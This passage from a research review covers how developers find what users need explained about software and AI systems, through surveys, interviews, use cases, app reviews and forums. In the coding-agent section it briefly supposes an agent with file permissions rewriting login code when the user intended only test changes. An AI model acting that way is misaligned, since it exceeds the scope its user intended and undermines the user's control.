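Stated interest can be compared with behaviour. In *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, Tran, Felfernig and colleagues (2023) built three simple recommender systems, for restaurants, tours and accommodation, and recorded whether 553 participants clicked an optional button such as "Why this restaurant?". The researchers assumed that the need for explanations would depend on the domain, and chose restaurants to represent decisions of low importance, tours those of average importance and accommodation those of high importance.

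Between 56% and 71% of participants opened the explanation in each domain and for each of three explanation types. The researchers found no statistically significant link between opening it and the domain, the participant's gender or nationality, or how much they liked the recommendation.

Tran and colleagues nevertheless point to a pattern in the percentages. For accommodation, 67% of those who gave the recommendation one star and 79% of those who gave it two opened the explanation, against 45% to 61% of those who gave it three or more. For restaurants the pattern was reversed, and 44% and 53% of the two least satisfied groups opened it, against 58% to 68% of the others. Tran and colleagues suggest that people want to know what went wrong with an important recommendation but don't waste time on a poor restaurant tip. This is plausible, but these differences could easily be due to chance,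 so developers shouldn't rely on them without a further test.

The experiment was also a weak test of how importance affects needs. The researchers had invented the restaurants, tours and flats, so the participants' choices had no real consequences, and 94% of the participants were students, who earned bonus points for taking part. The button also covered only one need, the reason for a recommendation. Participants could not use it to ask what the service fee included or who could see their answers.

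### Drones, cars and robots

AI systems can affect people who do not operate them. *Toward Stakeholder-Driven Explainability for Ethically Constrained Physical-AI Decisions* (Hernandez, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports on five focus groups about autonomous drones for emergency response. The 20 participants included people with experience of autonomous systems, ethics experts, people with operational experience, and community members with no special expertise. They discussed ten ethical dilemmas that might arise with such drones. The researchers derived seven categories of explainability requirements from 282 coded segments of these discussions.

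Four of the categories cover familiar XAI concerns, including the reasons for a decision and epistemic transparency, which is roughly what the system knows and how sure it is. The other three cover subjects that researchers had explored less:

- communication with people during an operation
- the accountability of the institutions involved
- the boundary between what the machine may decide and what a human must decide

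If a drone abandons one search to begin another, for example, a rescue worker may need to know immediately, while a relative may later ask who authorised the drone to make that choice. The art historians similarly asked who was responsible for their search tool, although much less was at stake.

In a follow-up survey, participants confirmed that the categories captured their concerns and said they preferred explanations based on these categories to generic ones. This shows that the researchers had understood the participants, but people outside the groups might have raised other concerns. The dilemmas were chosen to be ethically difficult, so questions about accountability probably came up more often than they would during a routine flight.

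Passengers in self-driving cars have fewer decisions to make but still ask questions. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) reports two studies in which participants observed driving scenarios and could ask about them. Asking was optional and unrewarded, so the questions reflect participants' own curiosity better than compulsory questions would. Few, if any, existing XAI methods could answer their specific questions. One difficulty is that an answer may require information from more than one of the car's subsystems. Participants valued concise answers and the chance to ask a follow-up question.

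A system can only answer questions about things it has recorded, so developers need to know what users will ask before deciding what to log. This is partly why *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) presents a collection of user questions. A language model can answer questions from a robot's logs, but it cannot explain why the robot stopped in a hallway if the logs don't contain the reason.

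### Chatbots

Researchers have used chatbots to explain other AI systems, and the conversations show what people ask when they can type anything. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) collected 40 conversations between people from four groups of disciplines and two systems that explained a model's predictions. Some questions were about the explanation on the screen, and others went beyond it, such as requests for a different kind of explanation. Many were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is or what "Swin Transformer" (an image recognition model) means. Participants would have had little reason to ask about some of these terms without the explanations, so an explanation can create new needs while it meets an old one.

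Counting such questions can be misleading. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes an experiment on loan applications in which 61 people sent 1,946 queries, about 32 each, to an assistant based on a language model. The interface suggested questions, and many queries repeated or resembled them. Others were greetings. Some participants asked whether the assistant itself thought the applicant was creditworthy, which is a request for a second opinion rather than an explanation of the first. The total shows that people will use such an assistant a lot, but it is weak evidence of what they would have asked without the suggestions.

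The largest body of material on users of general chatbots comes from *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and January 2025, crowd workers in the United States talked to one of six language models, all now outdated, about whatever they liked. They then answered questions about the experience from an automated interviewer, also a language model. The researchers kept 1,206 sessions after filtering out incomplete and careless responses.

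One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, displayed its reasoning before it answered. Some participants liked seeing how the chatbot had arrived at its response, and some explicitly requested such a display, while others wanted it to be optional. Participants also doubted whether the answers were credible. One complained of getting good reasons in favour of something "but nothing about the negatives." Participants also often wanted current information and pictures, but these are feature requests rather than explanation needs.

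The interviewer asked people whether the chatbot had understood them, met their needs and seemed credible, but not what they wanted explained. It brought up credibility in only 37% of the sample of sessions the researchers checked by hand, so doubts about sources may have been more common than the interviews suggest.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) reports that Joshi and colleagues compared chatbot answers with no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning and with references after the response. Users were most satisfied with the references, which let them check an answer for themselves. But satisfaction with a format is only indirect evidence of a need, because participants may have liked the references without opening any of them.

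These chatbot studies barely cover memory, meaning what a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations and how this affects later ones. The closest match is the question Sipos and colleagues added about whether a system learns from the user's own activity. Their example is a user asking whether a chatbot's provider tracks their conversation and uses it for training. Users may also wonder why a chatbot brought up something they mentioned weeks ago, or how to make it forget. A team whose product has a memory feature should ask users about it directly.

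None of these researchers sorted explanation needs into the five categories, including Liu and colleagues and Tran and colleagues, who had by far the largest samples of AI users. Their studies therefore provide no figures for AI products to compare with the 2023 shares, and don't show whether interaction would also account for half of chatbot users' questions.

### Coding agents and other systems that act

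A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software development tasks by itself, including editing files and running commands. Its users still ask about its outputs. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes an agent that proposed a fix for a fault in .NET, Microsoft's software development platform. The lead developer was not satisfied with the fix alone and asked what had caused the fault. This is a single case, but it shows that users may need an explanation even when the code works. Without knowing the cause, a developer can't tell whether the fix removes the fault or only hides it.

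Developers also ask agents to explain things other than the agents themselves. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) reports that participants most often asked the agent to generate code, but also often asked about the codebase they were working on. The agent usually summarised its changes at the end of a task, which told participants what it had done. One participant was still puzzled that the agent was good at generating code but bad at basic commands, which shows an implicit need to know what it could be trusted with.

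Much of what an agent does can't be seen in the finished code. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more to check the patterns from the interviews. Practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see: outputs, file changes, logs and the reasoning the agent displayed. They were less clear about how the agent made decisions, what it did with data and what else it was doing in the background. These gaps concern privacy and the way the work was carried out as much as the model.

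Such uncertainty becomes a practical problem when an agent stops in the middle of a task to ask for permission to run a command or open a file, and the user has to decide on the spot. Salerno and colleagues found that the decision depends on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fits the task, the agent's environment, and how familiar the user is with the agent. The table lists these factors, with examples of the explanation needs each could lead to.

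| What practitioners consider | What they may need to know before approving a command |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which files and services can the command reach? |
| Risk | Could it delete something or send data elsewhere? Can I undo it? |
| Fit with the task | Why does the agent need this command for what I asked it to do? |
| Environment | Will it run on a test copy or on the live system? |
| Familiarity with the agent | What has the agent done with this kind of command before? |

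When a request shows only the text of the command, users can answer few of these questions from it, and only if they can read the command. Practitioners were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive actions, access to sensitive data, or anything outside the task they had given.

But many users don't stop to ask. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. This habit was more common among developers who gave their agents more autonomy and among those who knew of security or privacy incidents. The second link may exist because heavy users both hear about more incidents and grow tired of approving requests, but the survey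 can't establish this. A team that waits for users to ask what a command does will hear little from people who approve it unread, even though they may need the explanation most.

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents that are bounded (they stay within limits), observable (people can see what they are doing) or reversible (people can undo what they did). Only observability is mainly a matter of explanation, since limits and an undo function are features that information can't replace. But these features also need explaining, because users are reassured by a limit only if they know where it is, and they need to know which actions they can reverse before they approve one that they can't.

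Existing products don't meet some of these needs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares five commercial agents with 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for agents, and reports sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Salerno and colleagues see a particular need to separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, a developer might let an agent edit the files in a project but intend it to change only the tests. If the agent then rewrites the login code, a message that it had permission is accurate but doesn't explain why it went beyond the task.

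## Asking users through surveys, interviews, focus groups and use cases

The simplest way to find out what people need explained is to ask them, but the question can easily lead them to report needs they don't have. Hypothetical bias, the why-not mentality and faulty recall all distort what users say, and a question that avoids one may introduce another.

### How answers go wrong

Someone who has never let an AI assistant manage their calendar can only imagine what they would want it to explain. They may ask how the model reasons, because they have heard that AI is a black box, and never think to ask how to restore a cancelled meeting. Explainability researchers call this "hypothetical bias", a term borrowed from experimental economics, where people tend to name a higher price for something when they don't have to pay it.

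A team can also describe an explanation and ask users whether they would like it, so that users don't have to imagine one themselves. Droste, Deters, Puglisi and Klünder did this in a 2023 study and named the tendency to say yes the "why-not mentality", where users accept any explanation because accepting seems to have no downside. Obaidi and colleagues add that people don't think of the possible downsides when they answer. The downsides appear later, when the explanation interrupts a task or, as *Identifying Explanation Needs* points out, reveals flaws in a system the user had thought flawless.

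The literature review *Towards Using Personas in Requirements Engineering* (2025) summarises the 2023 study as an online survey and interviews that led to four personas, invented users who each stand for a group of real ones. Puglisi's bachelor's thesis, *Developing Personas for Explainability Requirements by Means of a User Study* (2023), describes the same design and outcome, so it very probably contains the study's data. Puglisi showed 70 people familiar features, such as video recommendations and an error message in a music app, and asked whether they needed an explanation. Depending on the feature, 45 to 64 of them said they did.

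The answers about video recommendations show that people may say they want an explanation even when they have little need for one. Forty-five of the 70 people wanted to know why they saw the videos they did, but 61 said they were aware of the reason. At least 36 therefore wanted an explanation of something they believed they already knew. Puglisi suggests that they wanted explanations to control what they saw, which may be true of some. But one of the ten people who also gave an interview said they needed an explanation, then clarified that they didn't care that much.

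A need that many respondents report may still be real. The music app's error message read little more than "Something went wrong", and one respondent asked for an error code because it would make the problem easier to look up. The total of 58 people who wanted more information doesn't show how many others had a use for it. *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users’ Perspective* reports that people don't naturally accept explanations of AI in their daily lives, which is hard to reconcile with approval rates of 64% to 91%.

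Asking about things that have already happened avoids much of this, but the answers depend on memory. A task in a complex program can have many steps, and Burgath and colleagues point out that people may not recall exactly which step they needed explained. They may remember that booking a business trip was confusing but not that a field called "cost object" caused the confusion. People also struggle to judge what they know, as Schmude (2024) found in *Information That Matters* among people asking about algorithmic decisions. A question such as "Do you understand how the assistant works?" may therefore measure confidence more than understanding.

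### Wording the questions

A leading question suggests the answer the researcher expects. For the error message, Puglisi asked, "Do you feel the need for a more thorough and informative explanation?", and the adjectives make it awkward to say no. A neutral version would ask what the person did the last time a song wouldn't play. Someone who pressed play again and forgot about it had no need worth meeting, but someone who searched the web for the message did, and their search terms show what they wanted to know. The neutral question takes longer to answer and analyse, and it doesn't produce a percentage.

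Droste and colleagues used neutral prompts in their survey of everyday software, and a team can reuse the wording from the questionnaire in the *Supplementary Material*. *Identifying Explanation Needs* took a middle approach with 66 participants in late 2024. It asked them directly for up to five explanation needs for each of three recently used programs, and gave an example from each of the five categories. The examples help people remember, but they also hint at the sort of answer the researchers expect.

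Suppose a company wants to know what its employees need explained about an AI assistant that drafts e-mails, searches files and changes calendar entries. The questions below start with a real task, make it easy for employees to say they need nothing explained, and introduce the categories of explanation needs only toward the end.

| Question | Reason for asking it this way |
|---|---|
| Open your history and find the last task you gave the assistant. What did you want to get done? | A record of a real task supports memory and leaves nothing to imagine |
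| Go through what happened. Where, if anywhere, did you stop, hesitate or try again? | This locates the problem without suggesting that an explanation would solve it |
| What did you want to know at that point? If nothing, write "nothing". | People can say no without feeling unhelpful |
| What did you do to find out? | Effort separates a need from polite interest |
| When the assistant last asked for your permission, what did you decide, and why? | Users often pass over this moment, and the question doesn't offer them more information |
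| Other people have wondered how to do something, why the assistant did something, what a word meant, what happens to their data, what the assistant remembers, or why the screen had changed. Does this remind you of anything that happened to you? | The categories come after the open questions, and people have to describe an event, not a wish |
| If the assistant could explain only one of the things you have mentioned, which should it be? | Saying yes to one explanation now costs the others |

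The last question still asks about a wish, but only about problems the person has had. Nobody has tested this set, so the company should try it on a few employees before using it more widely. All seven questions suit an interview. A survey should probably keep only the first four and the one with the categories, because people often abandon long surveys.

Choosing whom to ask matters as much as wording the questions. In Schmude's study, participants who thought a system was high-risk asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. If the company hears only from employees who like the assistant, it may get many questions about settings and none about why management introduced it.

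### Three methods at one company

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* compared how much focus groups, interviews and surveys each elicit when applied to the same personnel management program. The study included two focus groups of six employees each, interviews with 18 employees and an online survey with 188 valid responses. The procedure was broadly the same for each method. Participants answered questions about how they used the program, had three minutes to try it, and received a short introduction to explainability.

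One focus group and nine interviewees saw the five categories, with examples, before naming any needs. The other focus group and nine interviewees named their needs first and saw the categories afterwards, an approach called a delayed taxonomy. The researchers used this approach for the whole survey because it had elicited the most needs in the interviews and focus groups.

In the table, a need that several people named counts only once for each method. The rows marked "not yet" show what people in the delayed version had named before they saw the categories. Personnel hours are the total time of everyone present, including the interviewer or moderator.

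| Method | Categories shown | People | Distinct needs | Needs per person | Personnel hours | Needs per personnel hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Not yet | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 7:34 | 12.7 |
| Interviews | Afterwards | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11:35 | 11.5 |
| Interviews | From the start | 9 | 105 | 11.7 | 10:21 | 10.1 |
| Focus group | Not yet | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 3:13 | 5.9 |
| Focus group | Afterwards | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 6:04 | 4.5 |
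| Focus group | From the start | 6 | 23 | 3.8 | 6:20 | 3.6 |
| Survey | Not yet | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 35:25 | 9.2 |
| Survey | Afterwards | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 39:01 | 9.3 |

With a delayed taxonomy, interviews produced 14.8 distinct needs per person, the focus group 4.5 and the survey 1.9. Repetition among participants explains little of this gap. Larger groups repeat each other more, which lowers the survey's count of distinct needs, but counting every mention still gives 16.3, 4.7 and 2.5 per person. The gap is more likely to arise because an interviewee has the interviewer's full attention, whereas six people in a focus group share one conversation and a survey respondent can stop typing at any time.

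Interviews in which people had not yet seen the categories yielded the most needs per personnel hour: 96 needs in 7 hours and 34 minutes, or about 12.7 an hour. The paper's text gives this rate as 12.42 and attributes it to the interviews that used the categories from the start, but those yielded only 10.1 an hour.

The time measurements also need caution, because the paper's text and table disagree. The text says interviews lasted 12 minutes on average with the taxonomy from the start and 16 with it delayed, while the table gives 34 and 38 minutes. For focus groups, the text gives 71 to 73 minutes and the table 52 to 54. Interviews are more efficient than focus groups by either set of figures, and the text's figures widen the gap. The measurements also leave out analysis, such as reading and sorting the 471 survey remarks, which took the team little time to collect.

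The case study had only one focus group for each version, so the groups' low yield may not be typical. Burgath and colleagues note that the focus groups Droste and colleagues ran for their extended 2025 article identified about ten needs per person in 60 minutes.

Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it and 188 (21%) gave usable answers. Many dropped out after the questions about how they used the program and the introduction to explainability, so those who stayed were probably more motivated than the average employee. The researchers excluded nonsense, such as a row of question marks, but also answers such as "I have no needs". Having no needs is a legitimate answer, and excluding it raises the average number of needs per person. If all 89 excluded people had no needs, the average would fall from 1.9 distinct needs per person to 1.3. These answers are worth keeping because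 they show how many users need no explanation.

The survey is useful for showing which needs are common. About 23% of the needs it collected repeated one already on the list, and respondents named one need 17 times. A team can use these repeats to decide which explanation to write first, although the researchers treat them as redundancy. Nine interviews are too few to rank needs this way.

The methods also turned up largely different needs. Of the 133 needs from the delayed interviews, 105 came up in neither the survey nor the focus group, even though 188 people had answered the survey. The researchers conclude that each method captures a different perspective and that companies should combine them. But people's questions about the program may also vary so much that another nine interviews would have added just as many new needs. The researchers don't report how far the needs from the two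 groups of interviewees overlapped, which would help decide between these explanations.

Both the number of needs and the overlap depend on which needs are treated as the same. One requirements engineer sorted the needs and consulted a second only when unsure, and the researchers didn't measure how closely two people would agree. A coder who drew finer distinctions would find more distinct needs and less overlap. The totals also include needs under the heading "feature missing", some of which may be feature requests. Without that category, the delayed version still gives 13.0 needs per person for interviews, 3.5 for the focus group and 1.6 for the survey.

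### When to show the categories

The researchers recommend collecting needs openly first and showing the categories afterwards, because seeing categories too early may limit what people think of. Interviewees who saw the categories later named 133 distinct needs, 26.7% more than the 105 named by those who saw them from the start. Eliciting needs took about 20 minutes per interview in both versions, but the whole interview took about four minutes longer when the categories came later, which reduces the advantage per personnel hour to about 13%.

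The timing of the categories may not have caused the difference. Each version had a different group of nine interviewees. The delayed group named 96 needs before seeing any categories, after less than 11 minutes of elicitation, while the other group needed nearly twice as long to reach 105. The delayed group may have included more talkative people, or people who had more trouble using the program. If three of them had each named nine or ten fewer needs, the difference would have disappeared. The researchers ran no significance tests and didn't systematically record how the interviewers behaved.

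After seeing the categories, the delayed group added 37 needs in about four personnel hours. That is roughly nine an hour, slower than in the open phase but still as fast as the survey. Some of these needs may have come from the extra time to think rather than from the categories, because no comparison group continued for another ten minutes without them.

The categories do seem to help people raise subjects they wouldn't mention on their own. None of the nine interviewees mentioned privacy or security in the open phase, and only one need from the whole survey concerned either. After seeing the categories, the interviewees and the survey respondents added three such needs per group. The numbers are tiny, but the survey of everyday software may have undercounted questions about data in the same way.

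Asking open questions before showing the categories is sensible even if it doesn't bring in more needs, because people who have seen the categories can't answer as if they hadn't. From the open answers, a team also learns what users think of unprompted and in what words, which is useful for writing the explanations.

### Asking people to comment on use cases

Interviews and surveys about recent experience require software that people have already used. A use case is a written description of how a person and a system interact to reach a goal, such as scheduling a meeting. It lists the starting conditions, the steps, the intended result, and extensions for cases where something goes differently. Requirements engineers can write use cases before a prototype exists, so Burgath and colleagues tested whether reading them is enough to bring out explanation needs.

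The 13 employees worked for Avacon Netz and had technical backgrounds. The researchers wrote six use cases for the grid program, Envilio, and six for Microsoft Teams, with 143 steps in total. A purpose-built tool showed each use case with a text field beside every step, where participants could type what they wanted explained. Half started with Envilio and half with Teams, so that practice wouldn't favour one program. The study lasted 40 to 50 minutes and produced 153 explanation needs, almost 12 per person.

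The same could work for the AI assistant. A step might read "The assistant searches the user's mail for earlier agreements with the client". One employee might ask whether it searches private folders too, and another what counts as an agreement. The developers could answer both questions in the design instead of having to change code later.

Burgath and colleagues compare their result with the interviews about the personnel program in which people saw the categories from the start and named about 12 distinct needs in 34 minutes. These interviews are the right comparison because the employees at Avacon Netz had also heard the five categories explained beforehand. But Burgath and colleagues don't report removing duplicates, so it is fairer to compare all mentions, which gives 11.8 needs per person for the use cases and 12.1 for the interviews.

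The use cases needed no interviewer. The 13 employees spent 45 minutes each, just under ten hours in total, and named about 16 needs per hour, compared with 10.5 per personnel hour in the interviews. These figures come from different people and different programs, so the comparison is rough. It also leaves out the work of writing the use cases, which a team can skip if its specification already contains them. A team that has to write twelve from scratch may be better off conducting interviews.

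Nobody checked whether the 153 needs arise when people use the two programs. Burgath and colleagues hoped that concrete steps would reduce hypothetical bias, and a step is easier to judge than a whole system. But someone reading a step still has to imagine the screen, and may ask where to find a button that they would see right away when using the program. Participants knew that both programs existed, which may have helped them picture the steps, and an unbuilt system would be harder to picture.

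Earlier usability research suggests that reading about software and using it could reveal largely different problems. Burgath and colleagues cite a study that compared experts' inspection of use cases with a test in which people used the software while thinking aloud. Of the types of problem found, 24% came up in both, 42% only in the inspection and 34% only in the test. Some of the problems found only in the inspection may have been real ones that the test missed, and others may never trouble a user. If explanation needs follow a similar pattern, a team that relies on use cases alone will miss many needs and prepare some explanations that nobody wants.

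Use cases about familiar software can prompt questions that users wouldn't have while using it, which Burgath and colleagues attribute to false memories. Someone who schedules meetings in Teams every day may no longer remember one of the steps. When they read that step in a use case, it conflicts with their memory and they ask about it, although they would carry it out in the program without hesitation. Use cases are also a poor way to find needs about the user interface, because they include almost no detail about what the screen looks like.

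### Choosing a method

*Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mood, age and gender are related to explanation needs, which might let a team predict needs without asking users. It used data from 66 participants in the survey of everyday software. Two of the 28 relationships examined were statistically significant: younger people and people with stronger mood swings had more needs about the user interface. With 28 tests, one or two such results are likely by chance alone, and the data contained only ten user interface needs. The questionnaire also measured people's usual mood, not their mood that day, so the results can't help a team decide when to send out a survey.

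Personas are also a risky shortcut if they are based on answers to leading questions. In Puglisi's first sorting of the answers, 44 of the 70 respondents were in one group that wanted nearly everything explained. A persona based on this group would lead developers to explain nearly everything, even though the answers may reflect the wording of the questions more than what users want.

A team that does ask its users can choose a method by working through these steps:

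1. Check whether people can use the system yet. If only a specification exists, ask about ten future users to comment on its use cases, and treat the results as provisional. As soon as there is a prototype, let people try it and interview them about what happened.
2. Count the users within reach. With up to about 20, interview as many as possible, since a survey would produce too few answers to show which needs are common. With hundreds, interview some of them first and use a survey afterwards to find out how widespread the needs are.
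3. Work out how much time is available. Nine interviews with a delayed taxonomy took the interviewers under six hours in total, not counting preparation and analysis. If even that is too much, shorten each interview to the open questions, which brought in the most needs per hour, and add a single question about privacy.
4. Hold a focus group if people need to hear each other's views, for example because departments disagree about what the assistant may do without asking. Don't use it to compile a long list of needs.

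Focus groups tend to produce themes, which are too general to serve as a list of needs. *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports five focus groups, with 30 people in all and an average length of 90 minutes, that produced three themes: tailor-made explanations, explanations about the security and privacy of personal data, and peer-reviewed explanations. These themes could inform a company's AI policy, but they aren't specific enough to write a help text from. The focus groups on rescue drones were similarly useful for working out who should be accountable for a decision, which people with different roles need to discuss.

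Following these steps, a company with 600 employees and two weeks to study its new assistant would run interviews and then a survey. In the first week, one person could interview nine employees, including some who avoid the assistant, and combine their answers into a list. If these interviews are as productive as those about the personnel program, the list will contain about 130 needs. In the second week, the company could send everyone the short version of the questions. Even if all 600 employees open the survey, the company should expect only about 125 usable answers at the rate of the personnel study, though a shorter questionnaire may do better. It can count how often each need on the list comes up, add any new needs, and start with the explanations that most people were missing. If the developers later plan to let the assistant book travel, they can return to the first step and show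 employees use cases for booking before building anything.

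## Finding needs in reviews, forum posts and user behaviour

Researchers can also find explanation needs without asking users, by counting how often people open each explanation, reading what they post online or watching how they use the software. These methods don't depend on what users imagine they would want. But they only cover users who do something visible, such as click, write or hesitate, so they miss explanation needs that users quietly put up with.

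### Counting requests for explanations

In 2023, Deters, Droste, Fechner and Klünder presented a technique called "explanations on demand". *Identifying Explanation Needs* describes how they built an explainer that offered explanations of various aspects at every point in a system, and recorded which ones participants requested. This counteracts the why-not mentality, because opening an explanation takes the user time.

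The technique takes a lot of work because developers have to write every explanation before they know whether anyone wants it. A program with 60 screens would need 300 texts, one per screen for each of the five categories. *Identifying Explanation Needs* describes this as infeasible in practice, especially for large systems. A language model could now draft the texts from the documentation, but someone would still have to check them. A team could also limit the explainer to the part of the program it is most worried about.

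Participants can only request explanations that the developers thought to offer. If no text explains why a colleague can see a calendar entry, the count for that question will be zero even if many people wonder about it. A text field beside the explanations, where users can write what else they wanted to know, would catch some of these questions. High counts can also mislead, since someone who opens three explanations may have had one question that the first two didn't answer.

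### What people ask in app reviews

App reviews already exist, and their writers chose what to write about. Unterbusch and colleagues developed a taxonomy from the 77 needs they found in 1,730 reviews of eight apps, then applied it to more reviews. The full set has 5,564 English reviews, drawn from 21 named apps and an older collection from unknown apps, and 285 of them (5.1%) contain an explanation need.

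The taxonomy has three categories of primary concerns, where the knowledge gap is the user's only problem, and two of secondary concerns.

| Concern | Category | What the user wants to know | Example | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Training | How to do something, what features exist, or what an action will lead to | How to edit in the app | 53 (18.6%) |
| Primary | Interaction | Why the app gave an output, why it works as it does, or what a symbol means | Whether red text means something is wrong | 59 (20.7%) |
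| Primary | Business | What the app is for, what it costs, or what happens to personal data | Whether one has to pay on every device | 37 (13.0%) |
| Secondary | Dissatisfaction | Why something has changed, is missing or doesn't work for this user | Why entries can be added but not edited | 92 (32.3%) |
| Secondary | Errata | How to fix an error, what caused it, or what a confusing message means | Whether it is a loading problem or a glitch | 44 (15.4%) |

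"Interaction" means something different here than in the five categories from the 2023 survey. Droste and colleagues use it for questions about how to operate software, which Unterbusch and colleagues mostly class as training. Unterbusch and colleagues also put privacy under business instead of giving it its own category.

Nearly half of the needs are secondary concerns, so a team that reads reviews to plan its explanations will also find problems to fix. Unterbusch and colleagues suggest that dissatisfaction is the largest category because people tend to express frustration in reviews, so the category shares are a poor guide to what users in general want explained.

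The proportion of reviews that express an explanation need also varied between apps. Unterbusch and colleagues found a need in 15 of 100 reviews of the McDonald's app and in none of 100 reviews of a fitness app. A team can't easily predict the figure for its own product. *From App Features to Explanation Needs* (2025) examined whether an app's features are related to its users' needs, and Obaidi and colleagues, in their taxonomy for app reviews, describe the known associations as weak. At the average rate, 200 reviews would contain about ten needs, too few to show which are common.

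Counting reviews can also understate the number of needs, because one review may contain several. In the collection Obaidi and colleagues used for their taxonomy, 786 of the 2,185 reviews with a need contained more than one.

Unterbusch and colleagues note that people with little technical experience may be less likely to write app store reviews, although they may need explanations most. Software without an app store page, such as an AI assistant a company built for its own staff, has no such reviews.

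### Detecting needs automatically

Since only about one review in 20 contains a need, Unterbusch and colleagues tested several ways to find these reviews automatically. The simplest was a rule that flagged any review with a question mark or the word "why". The best was BERT, an early language model that they trained further on labelled reviews. They first compared the methods on 522 reviews, half of which contained a need, and the rule and BERT did equally well. BERT found 94% of the needs (its recall), and 93% of the reviews it flagged contained one (its precision).

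They then tried both methods on 486 reviews of four other apps, in which needs were as rare as usual.

| Result on the four other apps | Simple rule | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of needs found (recall) | 67% | 79% |
| Share of flagged reviews that contained a need (precision) | 39% | 37% |
| Weighted F-score | 81% | 86% |

Only 24 of these reviews contained a need, so BERT found 19 and the rule found 16, a difference of only three reviews. Eighteen of the 24 were about one app, WeChat, which leaves six for judging how well the methods work on the other three apps.

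BERT's precision fell from 93% to 37% on the four apps, mostly because needs were rare in their reviews rather than because the apps were unfamiliar. In both tests, BERT wrongly flagged about 7% of the reviews without a need. The four apps had 462 such reviews, so BERT raised about 32 false alarms, compared with 19 correct hits. Any method that looks for something this rare will raise many false alarms unless it is almost never wrong about the other reviews.

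The weighted F-score hides this problem. It is F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where P is precision, R is recall, and β is how much more important recall is than precision. Unterbusch and colleagues set β to 19.52 because a person would have to read that many unsorted reviews to find one need. With such a high β, precision hardly affects the score. BERT scores 79% on reviews with a need, and would still score 78% if its precision were 10%. The overall figure of 86% is the average of this 79% and the 93% that BERT scored on reviews without a need.

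A team using BERT would have read about 51 reviews instead of 486 and found 19 of the 24 needs. Unterbusch and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable, but they want recall above 90% before anyone relies on the method, because otherwise someone has to search the remaining reviews by hand. That standard is sensible for a team that must not miss a rare question, for example about security. A team that only wants the most common questions can accept lower recall, as long as the method doesn't keep missing the same kind of need.

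People also disagree about the labels that researchers use to test such methods. When two raters independently labelled 485 reviews, both saw a need in 13, and only one saw a need in another 24.

### From a review to the team that can answer it

After finding a need, a company still has to work out who can answer it. Obaidi, Deters and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews*, tried to make this easier at Graphmasters, a German company that makes navigation apps. They collected 2,366 reviews of four of its apps and filtered them by German and English words and phrases. Two requirements engineers then checked the results and read the reviews the filter had not selected.

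The engineers found 158 needs. The filter had caught 131 of them (83% recall), but only 24% of the items it flagged were real needs. It reduced the reading by more than three quarters but missed 27 needs. Word lists were much worse at choosing a category. The better of two lists assigned the right category to only 41% of the needs, even though the researchers had developed it from the same reviews, so people still had to categorise the needs themselves.

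To link categories to teams, the researchers asked four members of the support staff which team could answer each question. For each category, they ranked the teams named in at least a quarter of the answers. For questions about what will happen if a user does something, 88% of the answers named the mobile team. For questions about algorithms, 42% named the routing team and 28% named support. For questions about the business, three teams tied at 28%.

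This list included the right team in 79.2% of cases, but the top team was right in only 52.5%, so about half of the questions would reach the wrong team first. The researchers tested the ranking on the same staff answers they had used to create it, so it might do worse on new reviews. One reason for the disagreement was that some staff named the support team because it usually replies to users, although the researchers had asked which team would know the answer.

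The search for existing answers may be more useful to other companies than the routing. Only 17 of the 158 needs had a suitable article on the support website. The company's earlier replies on Google Play covered another 126, and staff had to write new replies for the other 15. A company that keeps writing similar replies to reviews could put the answer in the app or on its help pages, where it would also reach people who never write a review.

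Obaidi and colleagues report that the company resolved 139 of the needs (88%). The others were too vague, such as a remark about "weird lines" on the map, or had nothing to do with the company, such as a question about a Volkswagen's built-in navigation system. One member of the support team judged which needs counted as resolved, and could include those the company still planned to resolve. Nobody asked the reviewers whether the answers had helped.

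### Forum posts and language models

People who post in a forum usually want an answer, and other users often ask for details before helping. A thread can therefore show what the person was trying to do, which a two-line review often leaves out. Forums also cover desktop programs and chatbots. In *Probing the Crowd Online* (2026), Droste, Wellhausen and colleagues used a partly automated analysis to study explanation needs in Reddit threads. Burgath and colleagues cite this as a successful earlier use of the five-category coding scheme. This suggests that the scheme can sort questions people ask each other as well as answers to a researcher, though it doesn't show which categories will be most common in a team's own forum.

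*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports no overall decline in help-seeking across 26 communities for informational advice, so forums may still be a useful source of user needs. Some of these communities cover technical support, Excel and programming, but many cover subjects such as law, medicine and personal finance. Questions about a particular program could still have moved elsewhere, so a team should check how active its own product's forum is before relying on it.

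Some forums also bring together people who have an algorithm imposed on them and would hardly call themselves its users. *QuaLLM*, a method for analysing forums with language models, processed more than a million comments from two Reddit communities of rideshare workers and found significant concerns about AI and the platforms' algorithmic decisions. Not all of these concerns are explanation needs, since a driver may object to the pay while understanding how the platform calculates it.

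The number of posts is a poor measure of how common a need is, because many people find an existing thread by searching and never post. One good answer can therefore keep a widespread question from being posted again. Views or votes on a thread, where available, would be a better measure.

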